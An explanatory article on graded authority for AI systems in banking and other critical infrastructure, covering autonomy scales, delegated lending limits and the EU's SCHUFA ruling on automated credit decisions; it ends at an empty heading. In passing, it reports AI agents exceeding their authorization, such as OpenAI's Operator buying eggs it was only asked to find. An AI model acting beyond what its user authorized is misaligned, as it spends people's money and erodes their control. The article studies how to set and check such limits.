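# Authority classes for AI decisions in finance and other critical infrastructure

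## What it means to give an AI system authority over a decision

An authority class defines what an artificial intelligence (AI) system may do with a given kind of decision and what human review applies. In the lowest class, the system only gathers facts. In higher classes, it recommends an answer or acts after a person approves, and in the highest, it acts alone. A bank that lets software refuse credit card applications on its own has put that decision in the highest class, even if the bank doesn't use the term.

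"Authority class" is a descriptive term with no settled definition among lawyers and supervisors. Much of the related work uses other names, as do the official scales compared in the next section. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) describes levels of delegated autonomy. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026) uses "decision class" for the category a request falls into, and separately records whether the system may act on the request automatically, needs approval, or acts while a person monitors.

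Most of the cases here come from finance because its rules are the most developed. In its 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes rapid adoption in credit scoring, fraud detection and customer service. It also finds that banks are more cautious about core financial decisions in the front office. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 55 percent of reported AI uses involved some automated decision-making and only 2 percent were fully autonomous. The split may have changed since then, but the survey suggests that most of the practical questions lie between no automated decision-making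 and full autonomy.

### The steps of a loan decision

Suppose a bakery asks its bank for $80,000 to replace its ovens. The bank first gathers the bakery's accounts, tax returns and credit history, then assesses them, mostly by estimating how likely the bakery is to repay. The assessment leads to a recommendation to lend at a certain rate, to lend less, or to refuse. A person or committee with the power to commit the bank approves or rejects that recommendation. Finally, the bank executes the decision by issuing the contract and paying out the money, or by sending a refusal. These steps become separate when software takes over some of them, but people tend to speak of "the decision" as a single event because one loan officer may do all of them in an afternoon.

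Han describes what this looks like in five areas of finance. The systems are AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps with tools rather than only answering questions.

| Area | Assist | Recommend | Act with approval | Act autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth management | Bring up information | Recommend an allocation | Carry out an approved rebalancing | Rebalance alone |
| Compliance and anti-money-laundering | Retrieve evidence | Recommend what to do with a case | Close or escalate the case | Monitor and act |
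| Credit | Retrieve credit data | Recommend terms | Issue approved terms | Approve, deny or price |
| Trading | Retrieve market data | Propose trades | Submit approved orders | Execute and adapt |
| Settlement between agents | Match records | Propose terms | Submit the settlement | Negotiate and settle |

Every column of the credit row can describe the same model. In the first, it collects the bakery's file and a loan officer does the rest. In the second, it also suggests a rate. The FSB report describes an unnamed medium-sized bank that falls roughly within these two columns. Its assistant extracts figures from financial documents and drafts the credit narrative for human approvers. Preparing a preliminary proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes. The assistant extracted financial data with over 80 percent accuracy, so the approvers still have a good deal to check.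 In the third column, the model issues the loan on terms that an officer has approved. In the last, it approves or refuses the loan by itself, and the bakery may never deal with a person.

Approval and execution are separate steps partly because time passes between them. Kurz and colleagues construct a case in which a payment passes its assessment and the bank then withdraws the authority to release it. A system that checks authority again at the moment of commitment holds the payment, while a system that relies on the earlier check releases it. The assessment was correct in both cases. They propose that a bank can delegate the assessment and still control whether the payment goes ahead.

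As the model moves to the right in Han's table, the bank needs more evidence about how it reached its result. A loan officer who has read a summary and refused the bakery has reasons of her own and can state them to the applicant, an auditor or a court. If the model refuses alone, no employee has reasons to give. The bank can only point to its records. Han distinguishes two things those records must support: explainability, which means establishing why the action occurred, and reproducibility, which means reconstructing the process that led to it. He calls the shortfall the Verifiability Gap. In simplified form:

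gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)

The first quantity rises as the institution delegates more authority. The second depends on what the institution has kept, and it can fall even if no one at the bank changes anything. In Han's experiment with real credit data, a routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the decision threshold. An auditor who has only the refreshed model cannot reproduce the original refusal.

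Han's experiments examine how a record loses its value. They do not measure how much more evidence each column needs, so the claim that the burden rises remains theoretical. It is convincing for credit, where a lender that refuses an applicant must explain why. But records can lose their value in the lower columns too. Han describes a chain in which one agent retrieves the file, another assesses the risk and the last decides. If a summary along the way drops an important fact about income, every later step proceeds without it. A human officer who reads only the summary would miss it too, so even a system that only gathers facts should record what it left out.

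### Capability, access and authority

A system's capability is what it can do, its access is what its technical permissions let it reach, and its authority is what the institution has allowed it to decide. People easily confuse the three because they often coincide in ordinary software, where a program that can make a transfer and has the right credentials makes the transfer.

Recent technical work on AI agents distinguishes authority from capability, access and autonomy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that can construct a valid request to a broker but has no authority to place the order. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may hold a valid token, a digital credential that opens a system, and still lack the delegated authority for a specific request. In *Agentic AI Autonomy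 Assessment* (2026), a study of supply chains, authority determines which decisions an agent may make, and autonomy describes how independently it makes them in practice.

A dispute over AI agents in US bank accounts shows how authority differs from capability and access. In October 2026 several large banks were blocking outside AI agents from customer accounts, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, which relayed reports by Reuters and Axios. Some customers had given AI assistants their usernames and passwords. The assistants could navigate a bank's website, and the passwords gave them access, but the banks had given them no authority. It was often unclear what the customers had authorized, since a person who wants help with a budget may not have agreed to a transfer. A banking source told Reuters that one cannot automatically call such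 activity unauthorized when the account holder shared the login voluntarily.

Authority over an account therefore has more than one source. Kurz and colleagues propose a design principle in which the customer's instruction, the institution's authority and the system's technical access each have a separate basis, and none of them confers the others. A bank also cannot determine from its access logs whether an agent has authority. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports a senior bank official's complaint that banks struggle to distinguish an agent that a customer authorized from one that has gone rogue. Some firms have responded by limiting access to match the authority they are willing to give. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, the brokerage Charles Schwab is developing connections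 that would let outside agents retrieve balances and do research but not move money.

The evidence that agents in these accounts went beyond their instructions is thin. It comes from Axios's reporting. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, and there are no confirmed reports of customers losing money. The evidence is stronger for a smaller case from February 2025. Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked Operator, an agent made by OpenAI, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered." He gave it his logins for grocery services so it could search, but it also bought the eggs. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

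Improving a model is therefore not enough to justify giving it a higher authority class. Han expects authority to level off below technical capability, at the point where an institution can still substantiate what the system did, and to level off sooner where the stakes are higher. This is a prediction, and he offers no data on how banks have set their limits.

### Delegated lending limits

Banks assigned different levels of authority over decisions long before they used AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, describes the practice in *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026), a booklet in its handbook for examiners. The OCC says a bank's lending policy typically sets out who may approve loans, change their terms and grant exceptions. Limits on this authority may be dollar amounts or percentages of the bank's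 capital.

In a laddered arrangement, the level of approval a loan needs depends on its size, the borrower's history, the risk rating and any exceptions to policy. If the bakery's loan officer may approve loans up to $50,000, she sends her recommendation on the $80,000 loan to a senior colleague. A much larger loan might go to a committee. The board generally reviews any commercial loan so large that a default would damage the bank's financial condition.

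Each arrangement has drawbacks. An individual approver is fast and clearly accountable, but may lack the knowledge, experience or ethics that the bank assumed when it set the limit. A committee shares knowledge, but it slows the bank down and can make it unclear who is responsible. The OCC recommends no single approach, but it tells examiners to determine whether the person who approved a loan had sufficient authority under the bank's limits, which is a different question from whether the loan was good.

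The loan officer may have the skill to judge an $80,000 loan, and she can open the file, but she is not allowed to approve it. An AI system's authority can be limited in the same way. In Kurz and colleagues' payment model, the system may release up to 50 units alone, but a payment of 60 needs a person's approval. A fixed limit on what a system may do without human approval is called an action ceiling.

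The parallel is weaker where volume matters. An officer with a limit of $50,000 sees a modest number of applications and may notice something odd about the last ten. A model with the same limit can repeat one mistake across thousands of loans, every one of them below the ceiling. The bank therefore also needs a limit on the total. Kurz and colleagues include a total limit because two payments can each fit within the remaining allowance when the system assesses them, but together exceed it.

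### Finance as critical infrastructure

Governments label certain services critical because so much else depends on them. In the United States, Presidential Policy Directive 21 of 2013 named sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, including financial services, energy, water and transportation. The European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 covers eleven sectors, including banking and financial market infrastructure such as trading venues. Most of the detailed duties for financial firms are in other laws, mainly the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which deals with failures of information technology.

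These lists classify services and the organizations that provide them, but they do not grade individual decisions. Wrongly refusing credit to one bakery does not endanger the supply of credit. A service's inclusion on a list is a reason to consider how far an error could spread beyond the customer concerned, as well as how much that customer could lose.

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) proves that lending decisions can each pass a sound check and still produce a bad overall outcome. The paper imagines two equally creditworthy groups of applicants, one of which has thin credit files, so estimates of its creditworthiness are less certain. Each lending model subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from its estimate and approves anyone whose score clears a threshold. Each model also treats any two applicants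 with the same score alike, so every decision passes the model's own consistency check. But the penalty lowers scores in the thin-file group, and fewer of its members get loans. The paper, written by researchers at Santander's AI lab, calls this result deliberately modest and leaves open how often it happens in real lending.

Lenders that appear independent of one another may also rely on the same suppliers. Han examined 24.4 million US mortgage applications from 4,487 institutions in the six largest reporting states between 2019 and 2023. Two underwriting systems, both controlled by government-sponsored enterprises, evaluated between 77.7 and 90.0 percent of automated credit decisions each year. More than a third of the lenders sent over 99 percent of theirs through a single provider. Han notes that these figures show shared reliance, not observed failures, but a fault in either system could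 affect many lenders. The FSB lists dependence on third parties and correlated behavior in markets among the ways AI could threaten financial stability.

The speed and visibility of the damage from a wrong decision differ between sectors. A wrong switching decision in a power grid can cut off a district within seconds, and everyone there notices. A skewed lending model can keep rejecting applicants one by one, without anyone noticing the pattern until someone compares the totals.

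### Automated decisions, decision support and customer-facing decisions

An automated financial decision takes effect without a person having meaningfully considered it. Decision support is AI output that informs a person who makes the decision and can decide otherwise. A customer-facing decision is a decision or commitment that reaches a customer directly, such as a refund, a refusal, an account freeze or a binding statement.

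Ordinary consumer lending already contains all of these. According to the OCC, automated credit processes sort applications into four results: auto-approve, auto-decline, recommended approve and recommended decline. The "auto" results are automated decisions. The "recommended" ones generally go to an employee for manual underwriting, which makes them decision support, provided that the employee really considers the case. Whether the employee's review meets that condition is a legal question with its own tests. Most decisions on unsecured loans are automated, and many bank managers prefer to automate as many as they can to save money.

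Automated decisions and decision support differ in who decides. A decision is customer-facing if it reaches a customer, so this category overlaps with both. An automatic refusal of a credit card is both automated and customer-facing. If an officer refuses a bakery's application after reading a model's recommendation, the decision is customer-facing but began as decision support. A trading system that adjusts the bank's own portfolio makes automated decisions that are not customer-facing.

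The overlap matters most when an institution has not noticed that it is making a decision. The FSB reports that chatbots now handle routine queries, payments and loan requests. A bank may treat its chatbot as a source of information and give it no authority to lend, but if the chatbot tells the bakery that its loan has been approved, the owner may order the ovens that afternoon.

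## Scales that grade how much an AI system may decide

In the 1970s, engineers began grading how work is divided between people and computers, and the newer scales for AI agents descend from theirs. A bank that wants to write down how much its chatbot may decide can use an existing scale. The choice matters because some scales describe what a person does while the system works and others describe what the institution permits, so the same system can be at level 3 on one scale and level 5 on another.

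A disputed card payment shows where they differ. Suppose the bakery's owner finds a charge on her business card that she doesn't recognize and reports it in the bank's app. The bank's AI agent collects the transaction record and the merchant's evidence, judges whether she made the payment, and chooses between a refund and a refusal. It credits refunds of $100 or less to her account at once. A supervisor watches a running list of these credits and can reverse any of them for ten days. Larger refunds and all refusals wait for an employee's approval.

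### Ten levels, then four functions

The oldest scale comes from the remote control of undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank examined how an operator and a computer could share the work of finding, recovering and handling objects underwater. They graded the computer's share in ten levels. These levels became widely known as worded in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

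At level 1 the computer offers no help, and an employee handles the bakery's claim alone. At level 2 it lists every possible response, at level 3 it narrows the list to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one, such as a refund. The computer also acts from level 5, where it issues the refund if the employee approves. At level 6 it issues the refund unless she vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then always informs her. At level 8 it informs her only if she asks, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores her.

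Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the employee does nothing. If she is at lunch, the refund waits at level 5 but goes through at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what she learns afterwards, a distinction that most of the newer scales drop.

Parasuraman and colleagues grade four functions separately, because a single ten-level scale cannot describe a system that does one part of the job alone and leaves another part to a person. The functions are acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out, and each is graded from fully manual to fully automatic. For an $800 refund, the bank's agent acquires and analyzes information almost automatically. Selection has a lower grade because an employee must agree, and execution is automatic once she does. For an $80 refund, all four functions are close to automatic.

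Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to guide choices about which functions to automate and how far. They also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, an employee who used to investigate disputes and now approves refunds has a different job, and she may be worse at it. It is doubtful that levels of automation predict such effects. In a reply to the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. It is therefore safer to use the levels to record who may do what than to predict how well people will do it.

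### Five roles for the person

Regulators can come to rely on scales of this type. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own AI agents by risk, cites the levels of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE, which both regulation and industry practice rely on. For AI agents, it adopts five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025).

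Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they name each level after the user's role. To show that autonomy is a design choice, they keep the model, tools and request fixed and change only the user's role. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

- **L1, operator.** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report when the user wants it.
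- **L2, collaborator.** The user and the agent divide the tasks and work in a shared document. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
- **L3, consultant.** The agent leads the planning and the work. It turns to the user for expertise and preferences, and the user can pause it and request changes.
- **L4, approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a login screen, or needs a signature on a consequential action.
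- **L5, observer.** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

When it reaches the final report, for example, an L3 agent asks the user what the report should contain, while an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a disengaged user may approve whatever the agent proposes, and that an agent may not recognize which of its actions are consequential.

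Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. The test they sketch for assigning a level fits poorly with their own definition. An evaluator first runs the agent alone and rates it L5 if it reaches a set success rate on all the main tasks. If it fails, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. This procedure measures the agent's capability by finding the least help it needs. A bank that treated the result as a permission would make the mistake that Feng and colleagues warn against elsewhere in the paper.

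The role names can also mislead, because two scales apply them to different parties. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the names describe the user, who is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a rival scale, published by Morris and colleagues in 2023, that labels the AI a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. A policy that permits "consultant-level" systems therefore needs to name its scale.

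Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which in the disputed payment is the bakery's owner. Read literally, their scale grades how much the agent involves her and leaves out the supervisor and the approving employee. A bank can still use the five roles, but it has to apply them to the employee who is accountable for the decision.

### The spectrum in the Mills Review

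The five role names reached financial regulation in July 2026. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, takes the names from Feng and colleagues and applies them to the work of financial firms. According to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), the Review makes recommendations for the regulator's board to consider, so the spectrum is not a rule.

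Mills includes a table of how firms' tasks may change along the spectrum. The examples below come from it.

| Level | Operations | Front office | Risk and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 Operator | Developer asks AI to draft or explain code | Adviser uses AI to summarize a client's circumstances | Analyst asks AI to summarize an identity file |
| L2 Collaborator | Finance team and AI build forecasts together | Customer and chatbot build a budget step by step | Investigator and AI build money-laundering case files |
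| L3 Consultant | AI drafts contract changes and pricing options; specialists guide and select | AI compares products and recommends; adviser directs and signs off | AI recommends small-business and specialist loans; underwriters guide unusual cases |
| L4 Approver | AI writes, tests and stages code; engineer approves each release | AI agent switches savings accounts; customer authorizes each step | AI investigates suspicious activity and drafts the report; analyst approves the filing |
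| L5 Observer | AI maintains code within mandates; engineers monitor outcomes | AI resolves service requests from end to end; staff review quality and complaints | AI adapts its detection strategies; staff watch for drift |

Mills offers these as illustrations and does not expect every task to move through all five levels. He thinks full autonomy is unlikely to be compatible with current UK regulation or public opinion.

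The approver in the table is sometimes an employee and sometimes a customer. At L4, an analyst who approves a report of suspicious activity checks the firm's work, while a customer who authorizes a savings switch consents to it but may be unable to check whether the firm compared the accounts properly. A bank that relies on the customer's click as its human review has the customer's consent but no human review of its work.

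Mills's levels also give the AI less authority than the levels with the same names in Feng and colleagues' scale. In Mills's table, L3 is decision support, in which the AI recommends and a person decides. An L3 agent in the original scale does most of the work itself. At L5, Mills expects people to step in when a system moves outside its agreed limits, whereas in the original scale the person is an observer who can only switch the system off. The Review is not fully consistent about L3, because one of its figures describes the AI as leading while the human gives guidance.

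Mills separates autonomy from automation. If a bank already assesses loan applications automatically and replaces the old software with AI, no person's role changes, so he finds little effect on autonomy. That is reasonable for a study of how jobs will change, but it is a poor guide to authority, because both the old system and the new one can refuse a loan without a person's involvement. A bank that used the spectrum to list only its newly autonomous systems could leave out some of its most consequential automated decisions.

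### Scales of what the institution permits

Two scales from 2026 start from what an AI system is allowed to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one that ExxonMobil researchers designed for the company's own AI reviews. This scale grades what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and, separately, what the company allows it to do from A1 to A5.

Reviewers first assess an agent's capability, which limits the authority it can receive. A C3 agent, which can plan and use tools on a task that a person defines, can receive A3 at most. Reviewers then judge whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether the company can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level. An application that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign before deployment.

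At A1, which Zheng and colleagues nickname "hands on," the agent performs a single bounded task when a person calls on it. At A2, "instructions on," it gives advice and people carry out every action. At A3, "eyes on," it acts under supervision, and each action must be approved by a person, be reversible, or have some way to limit the damage. At A4, "mind on," people set the goals and limits but don't approve individual steps, some of which may be irreversible. At A5, "mind off," the company sets policies and the agent makes the decisions within them.

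The typical failure changes with the level of authority. At A2, it is bad advice, which a person may catch. At A3, it is an unwanted action by the system. At A4, the fault more often lies in the goals and limits that people set beforehand, and at A5, in the decision to delegate.

Zheng and colleagues apply the scale to two working systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and carry out the whole repair, which makes it C4, but the company holds it at A3 because an unchecked repair job could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but stays at A2, where it only advises, because a wrong choice of equipment is nearly impossible to undo once it is down a well, and a mistake could injure people.

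The second case shows how the physical sectors differ from most of retail banking. A bank can usually take back a mistaken $80 credit, but Zheng and colleagues treat commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible, however good the agent is. They want different reviewers to assign the same level to similar systems, but they leave measuring how much reviewers' judgments vary to future work. Both cases come from the company that wrote the scale, so they show that it is usable there but provide little evidence of how well it would work elsewhere.

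*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a similar scale, Risk-Aligned Independence Levels (RAIL). At RAIL 0 the system retrieves and presents information. At RAIL 1 it also makes recommendations, and a person decides and performs any consequential action outside the system. At RAIL 2 the system may perform such actions itself, each with explicit human approval. At RAIL 3 it may perform a defined class of them without individual approval, but must escalate at set boundaries. At RAIL 4 it coordinates broader tasks under supervision. The first three levels closely match the first three columns of Han's table for finance, and RAIL splits his last column in two.

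Cuneo and colleagues set an agent's permissions in an Agent Operating Envelope, a record of which actions the agent may take, with which accounts, tools and counterparties, within what limits, for how long, and when it must escalate. The RAIL number summarizes the envelope but grants no permissions itself, and the envelope remains authoritative. They grade each action separately, so one system can have several levels.

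Cuneo and colleagues give the example of an invented bank with an assistant that explains bills and arranges payments. The assistant may read account data and prepare payments freely, but the customer must approve each one, which makes it RAIL 2. A later mandate to manage investments might reach RAIL 3 after a separate authorization. Coordinating investments with bills might require RAIL 4, with a rule that no investment may use money reserved for an approved bill. Cuneo and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet tested whether the method improves real deployment decisions.

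### One dispute on six scales

The bank's dispute agent can now be placed on each scale. These placements apply the published definitions to an invented system and treat the bank's employee as the user. Some of the placements are arguable.

| Scale | $80 refund, issued without approval | $800 refund, approved by an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 7 | Level 5 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | All four functions close to automatic | Selection shared with a person, the rest close to automatic |
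| Feng and colleagues | L4 | L4 |
| Mills | L5 | L4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | A3 | A3 |
| Cuneo and colleagues | RAIL 3 | RAIL 2 |

Two of the scales give both refunds the same level. Feng and colleagues grade the agent as a whole, and they assign L4 to an agent that acts alone on small matters and requests a signature on large ones. Zheng and colleagues allow A3 systems to act either with approval or reversibly under supervision, so the approved refund and the reversible one are both A3. An auditor who sees "A3" in the bank's records cannot tell whether anyone agreed before the money moved. RAIL separates the two refunds by whether someone approved them beforehand, so it is the more useful label for a bank whose main control is approval.

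The reverse happens if the supervisor stops watching the list and instead checks a sample of refunds each month. The $80 refund moves from level 7 to level 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the supervisor now learns of a refund only by looking for it. It probably moves from A3 to A4, because nobody supervises the individual steps. It stays at RAIL 3 and at L5 in the Review's spectrum, even though the bank has ended live supervision.

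Mills expects firms to fully automate routine, low-risk and reversible work, and to keep human approval, review or escalation for higher-risk work, including reviewing disputed transactions. The $80 claim fits both descriptions. Which one applies depends on how much the bank thinks is at stake, and none of the six scales measures that directly.

### What a single number leaves out

Suppose the same bank has another agent that pays suppliers' invoices of up to $50,000 without individual approval. It acts within a defined mandate and escalates anything larger, so it is RAIL 3, like the small refunds. The label doesn't show how much money is involved, whether the bank can get it back, how quickly a person could intervene, or how many outsiders a mistake would reach, so a manager who reads only the label would think the payments and the refunds need the same care.

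de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues accept this objection to their own scale. It runs from L0, where a person reviews every output before anything happens, through L1, where the agent proposes and a person approves, to L2, where the agent acts within tight limits under live monitoring. L3 agents have broad limits and periodic audits, and L4 agents face only checks after the fact and reviews of exceptions. They describe these levels as an "executive simplification." The working record is an authority profile with eight dimensions, which the table applies to the two agents.

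| Dimension | Refunds up to $100 | Invoices up to $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Execution autonomy | Acts without approval | Acts without approval |
| Decision scope | One type of claim | One type of payment |
| Materiality | Small loss per error | Large loss per error |
| Reversibility | Bank can reverse the credit for ten days | Bank may be unable to recover the money |
| Oversight latency | Supervisor can act in time | Money may leave before anyone looks |
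| External exposure | The bank's own customers | Outside suppliers and their banks |
| Data sensitivity | Customers' card histories | Suppliers' bank details |
| Tool criticality | Can credit customer accounts | Can send money out of the bank |

The agents match on the first dimension, which is roughly what RAIL records, but differ sharply on several others. Canada's federal government instead grades an automated decision by its likely impact.

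Averaging a profile back into a single number can hide a serious risk. Suppose the bank scores each dimension from 1 (little concern) to 5. An agent that scores 1 on seven dimensions and 5 on reversibility, because nobody can undo its actions, averages 1.5. A second agent that scores 2 on everything averages 2. The average ranks the first agent as safer, although it is the only one that can do permanent damage. In a related profile of an agent's risks, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues rule out this kind of offsetting. They require access to payments, effects on regulated customers, security exposure and the right to take irreversible actions to stay visible whatever the other scores are.

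They also show how a profile turns into permissions. Starting from every action the agent could perform, the bank applies two filters:

actions the agent may take alone = authority filter (policy filter (all possible actions))

The policy filter removes actions the bank forbids outright. The authority filter then uses the agent's role, its profile and the current risk to select what the agent may do without asking. For the dispute agent, an $80 refund passes both filters. An $800 refund passes only the first, so it goes to an employee. Opening an unrelated customer's file fails the first filter, even if an employee approves it. A single level has no obvious place for forbidden actions like this, because it describes how much a person must be involved.

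A profile is more complex than a single level. Eight dimensions with only three grades each allow 3⁸, or 6,561, profiles, compared with five levels on the simple scale. Two reviewers can disagree about any of the eight grades. Zheng and colleagues argue for few levels with plain meanings because lawyers and risk staff take part in the reviews alongside engineers, and people may ignore a complicated framework or apply it inconsistently. Their argument is based on experience in one company, but it is plausible for a bank that must grade hundreds of systems.

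Keeping both the level and the detailed profile is the more convincing answer. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues retain the level as a summary of the profile, much as Cuneo and colleagues retain RAIL as a summary of the envelope. A board can then quickly see how many agents act without approval, while engineers and auditors work from the detailed record. The arrangement fails if staff treat the level as the definition of what an agent may do. If the bank raised the refund limit from $100 to $5,000, the agent would still be RAIL 3, and anyone who watched only the level would miss the change. In de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues' design, raising the level itself requires a formal human decision.

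### Where deployed systems sit

Surveys show only roughly how much authority working systems have. The 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found very little full autonomy, but it is now mostly of historical interest because, according to Mills, agents were effectively absent from surveys of that period.

Mills reports newer figures from a 2026 global survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. In it, 81 percent of firms were adopting AI at some level, and 40 percent had reached the more advanced stages of scaling it up or transforming their business with it. More than half of the industry respondents were piloting or deploying agents, though most of those deployments were limited in scope and subject to human oversight. Customer support was the leading front-office use, at 74 percent, which means many of the systems firms are adopting deal with customers or the staff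 who serve them.

Mills also drew on 140 written submissions and on meetings with firms. He concludes that in early retail finance deployments, people mostly act as operators or collaborators, the two lowest levels of his spectrum. Software development has gone further, and some developers now act as consultants or approvers for coding agents. Zheng and colleagues likewise expect most real applications of AI agents in any industry to operate between A1 and A3.

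The two surveys measure different things, so they do not form a trend. The 2024 survey reported shares of AI uses in the UK, graded by how much of the decision was automated. The Cambridge figure is a share of organizations worldwide, and it counts a firm with one small pilot the same as a firm with agents in every department. It shows that agents spread quickly in about two years, but not how much authority organizations gave them. A bank would count toward the "more than half" whether its employees approve every refund an agent proposes or its agent issues refunds alone.

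## When decision support becomes an automated decision

An AI system normally falls into a lower authority class when an employee must approve its proposals, because the employee is supposed to make the decision. But if the employee approves every proposal without considering it, a court may treat the system's output as the decision. The bank would then owe the customer duties it thought it had avoided.

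The European Union, the United Kingdom and California each have a test for distinguishing decision support from an automated decision. The tests protect individuals, so the bakery's $80,000 loan is a poor example if the bakery is a company. Suppose instead that its owner applies for a personal loan of $10,000. Software calculates a credit score from her income and payment history, and an employee sees the score before the bank refuses her. Whether the refusal is automated depends on what the employee did with the score, and the tests differ on how much the employee must do for it not to count as automated.

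### "Solely" in the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing." Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, lists three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or significantly affect the person. Refusing a loan meets the last condition, and the GDPR's introductory text uses the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

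The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads the article as a prohibition in principle, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a law firm's analysis. The customer therefore does not have to object first, even though the article uses the word "right". A bank needs one of three exceptions before it automates a decision: the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, a law authorizes it, or the customer has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the customer can obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

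Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision counts as "solely" automated unless someone with the authority and competence to change it exercises meaningful oversight. If the bank paid a clerk just to click "confirm" on each score, its decisions would still count as solely automated.

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the change. The governments agreed their position on the whole proposal on October 21, 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations with the European Parliament can begin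 only once it has agreed its own position. The existing article applies until Parliament and the Council adopt a text.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case on Article 22 is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A German bank had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, based on a score from SCHUFA. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts that she asked the agency to explain the logic behind the score and to erase data about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weights used in the calculation as a trade secret. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint. She sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

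SCHUFA argued that it supplied information and the bank made the decision. The CJEU saw that this could leave OQ without an explanation of the score, because the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA, if it had made no decision, did not have to. The court therefore read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of the score.

The ruling depends on how lenders used the scores. According to the Wiesbaden court, lenders refused applicants with an insufficient score "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that the score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that people at the bank may have been involved, but they followed the score in almost every case. Any such involvement did not take the score outside Article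 22.

Suppose that 1,000 applicants fall below a bank's usual threshold. If the bank refuses 980 of them, that is strong evidence that it draws strongly on the score. The case is much weaker if its loan officers approve 400 applicants after finding other evidence that those applicants can repay. The CJEU gave no percentage, so a bank that refuses 800 cannot be sure whether it meets the "draws strongly" test.

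The CJEU accepted the Wiesbaden court's description of lending practice without investigating it, so someone who challenges another lender's use of scores would need evidence of what that lender does. The ruling also doesn't make credit scoring unlawful. As the law firm Michalsons notes, the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provides a valid exemption.

The ruling applies less clearly when a bank calculates the score itself. The bank then has both the decision and the explanation, so the gap that troubled the CJEU does not arise. But an officer who refuses nearly everyone with a low score adds just as little to the decision whether the bank calculated the score or bought it, so a bank would be unwise to assume that building its own model avoids the ruling.

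### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

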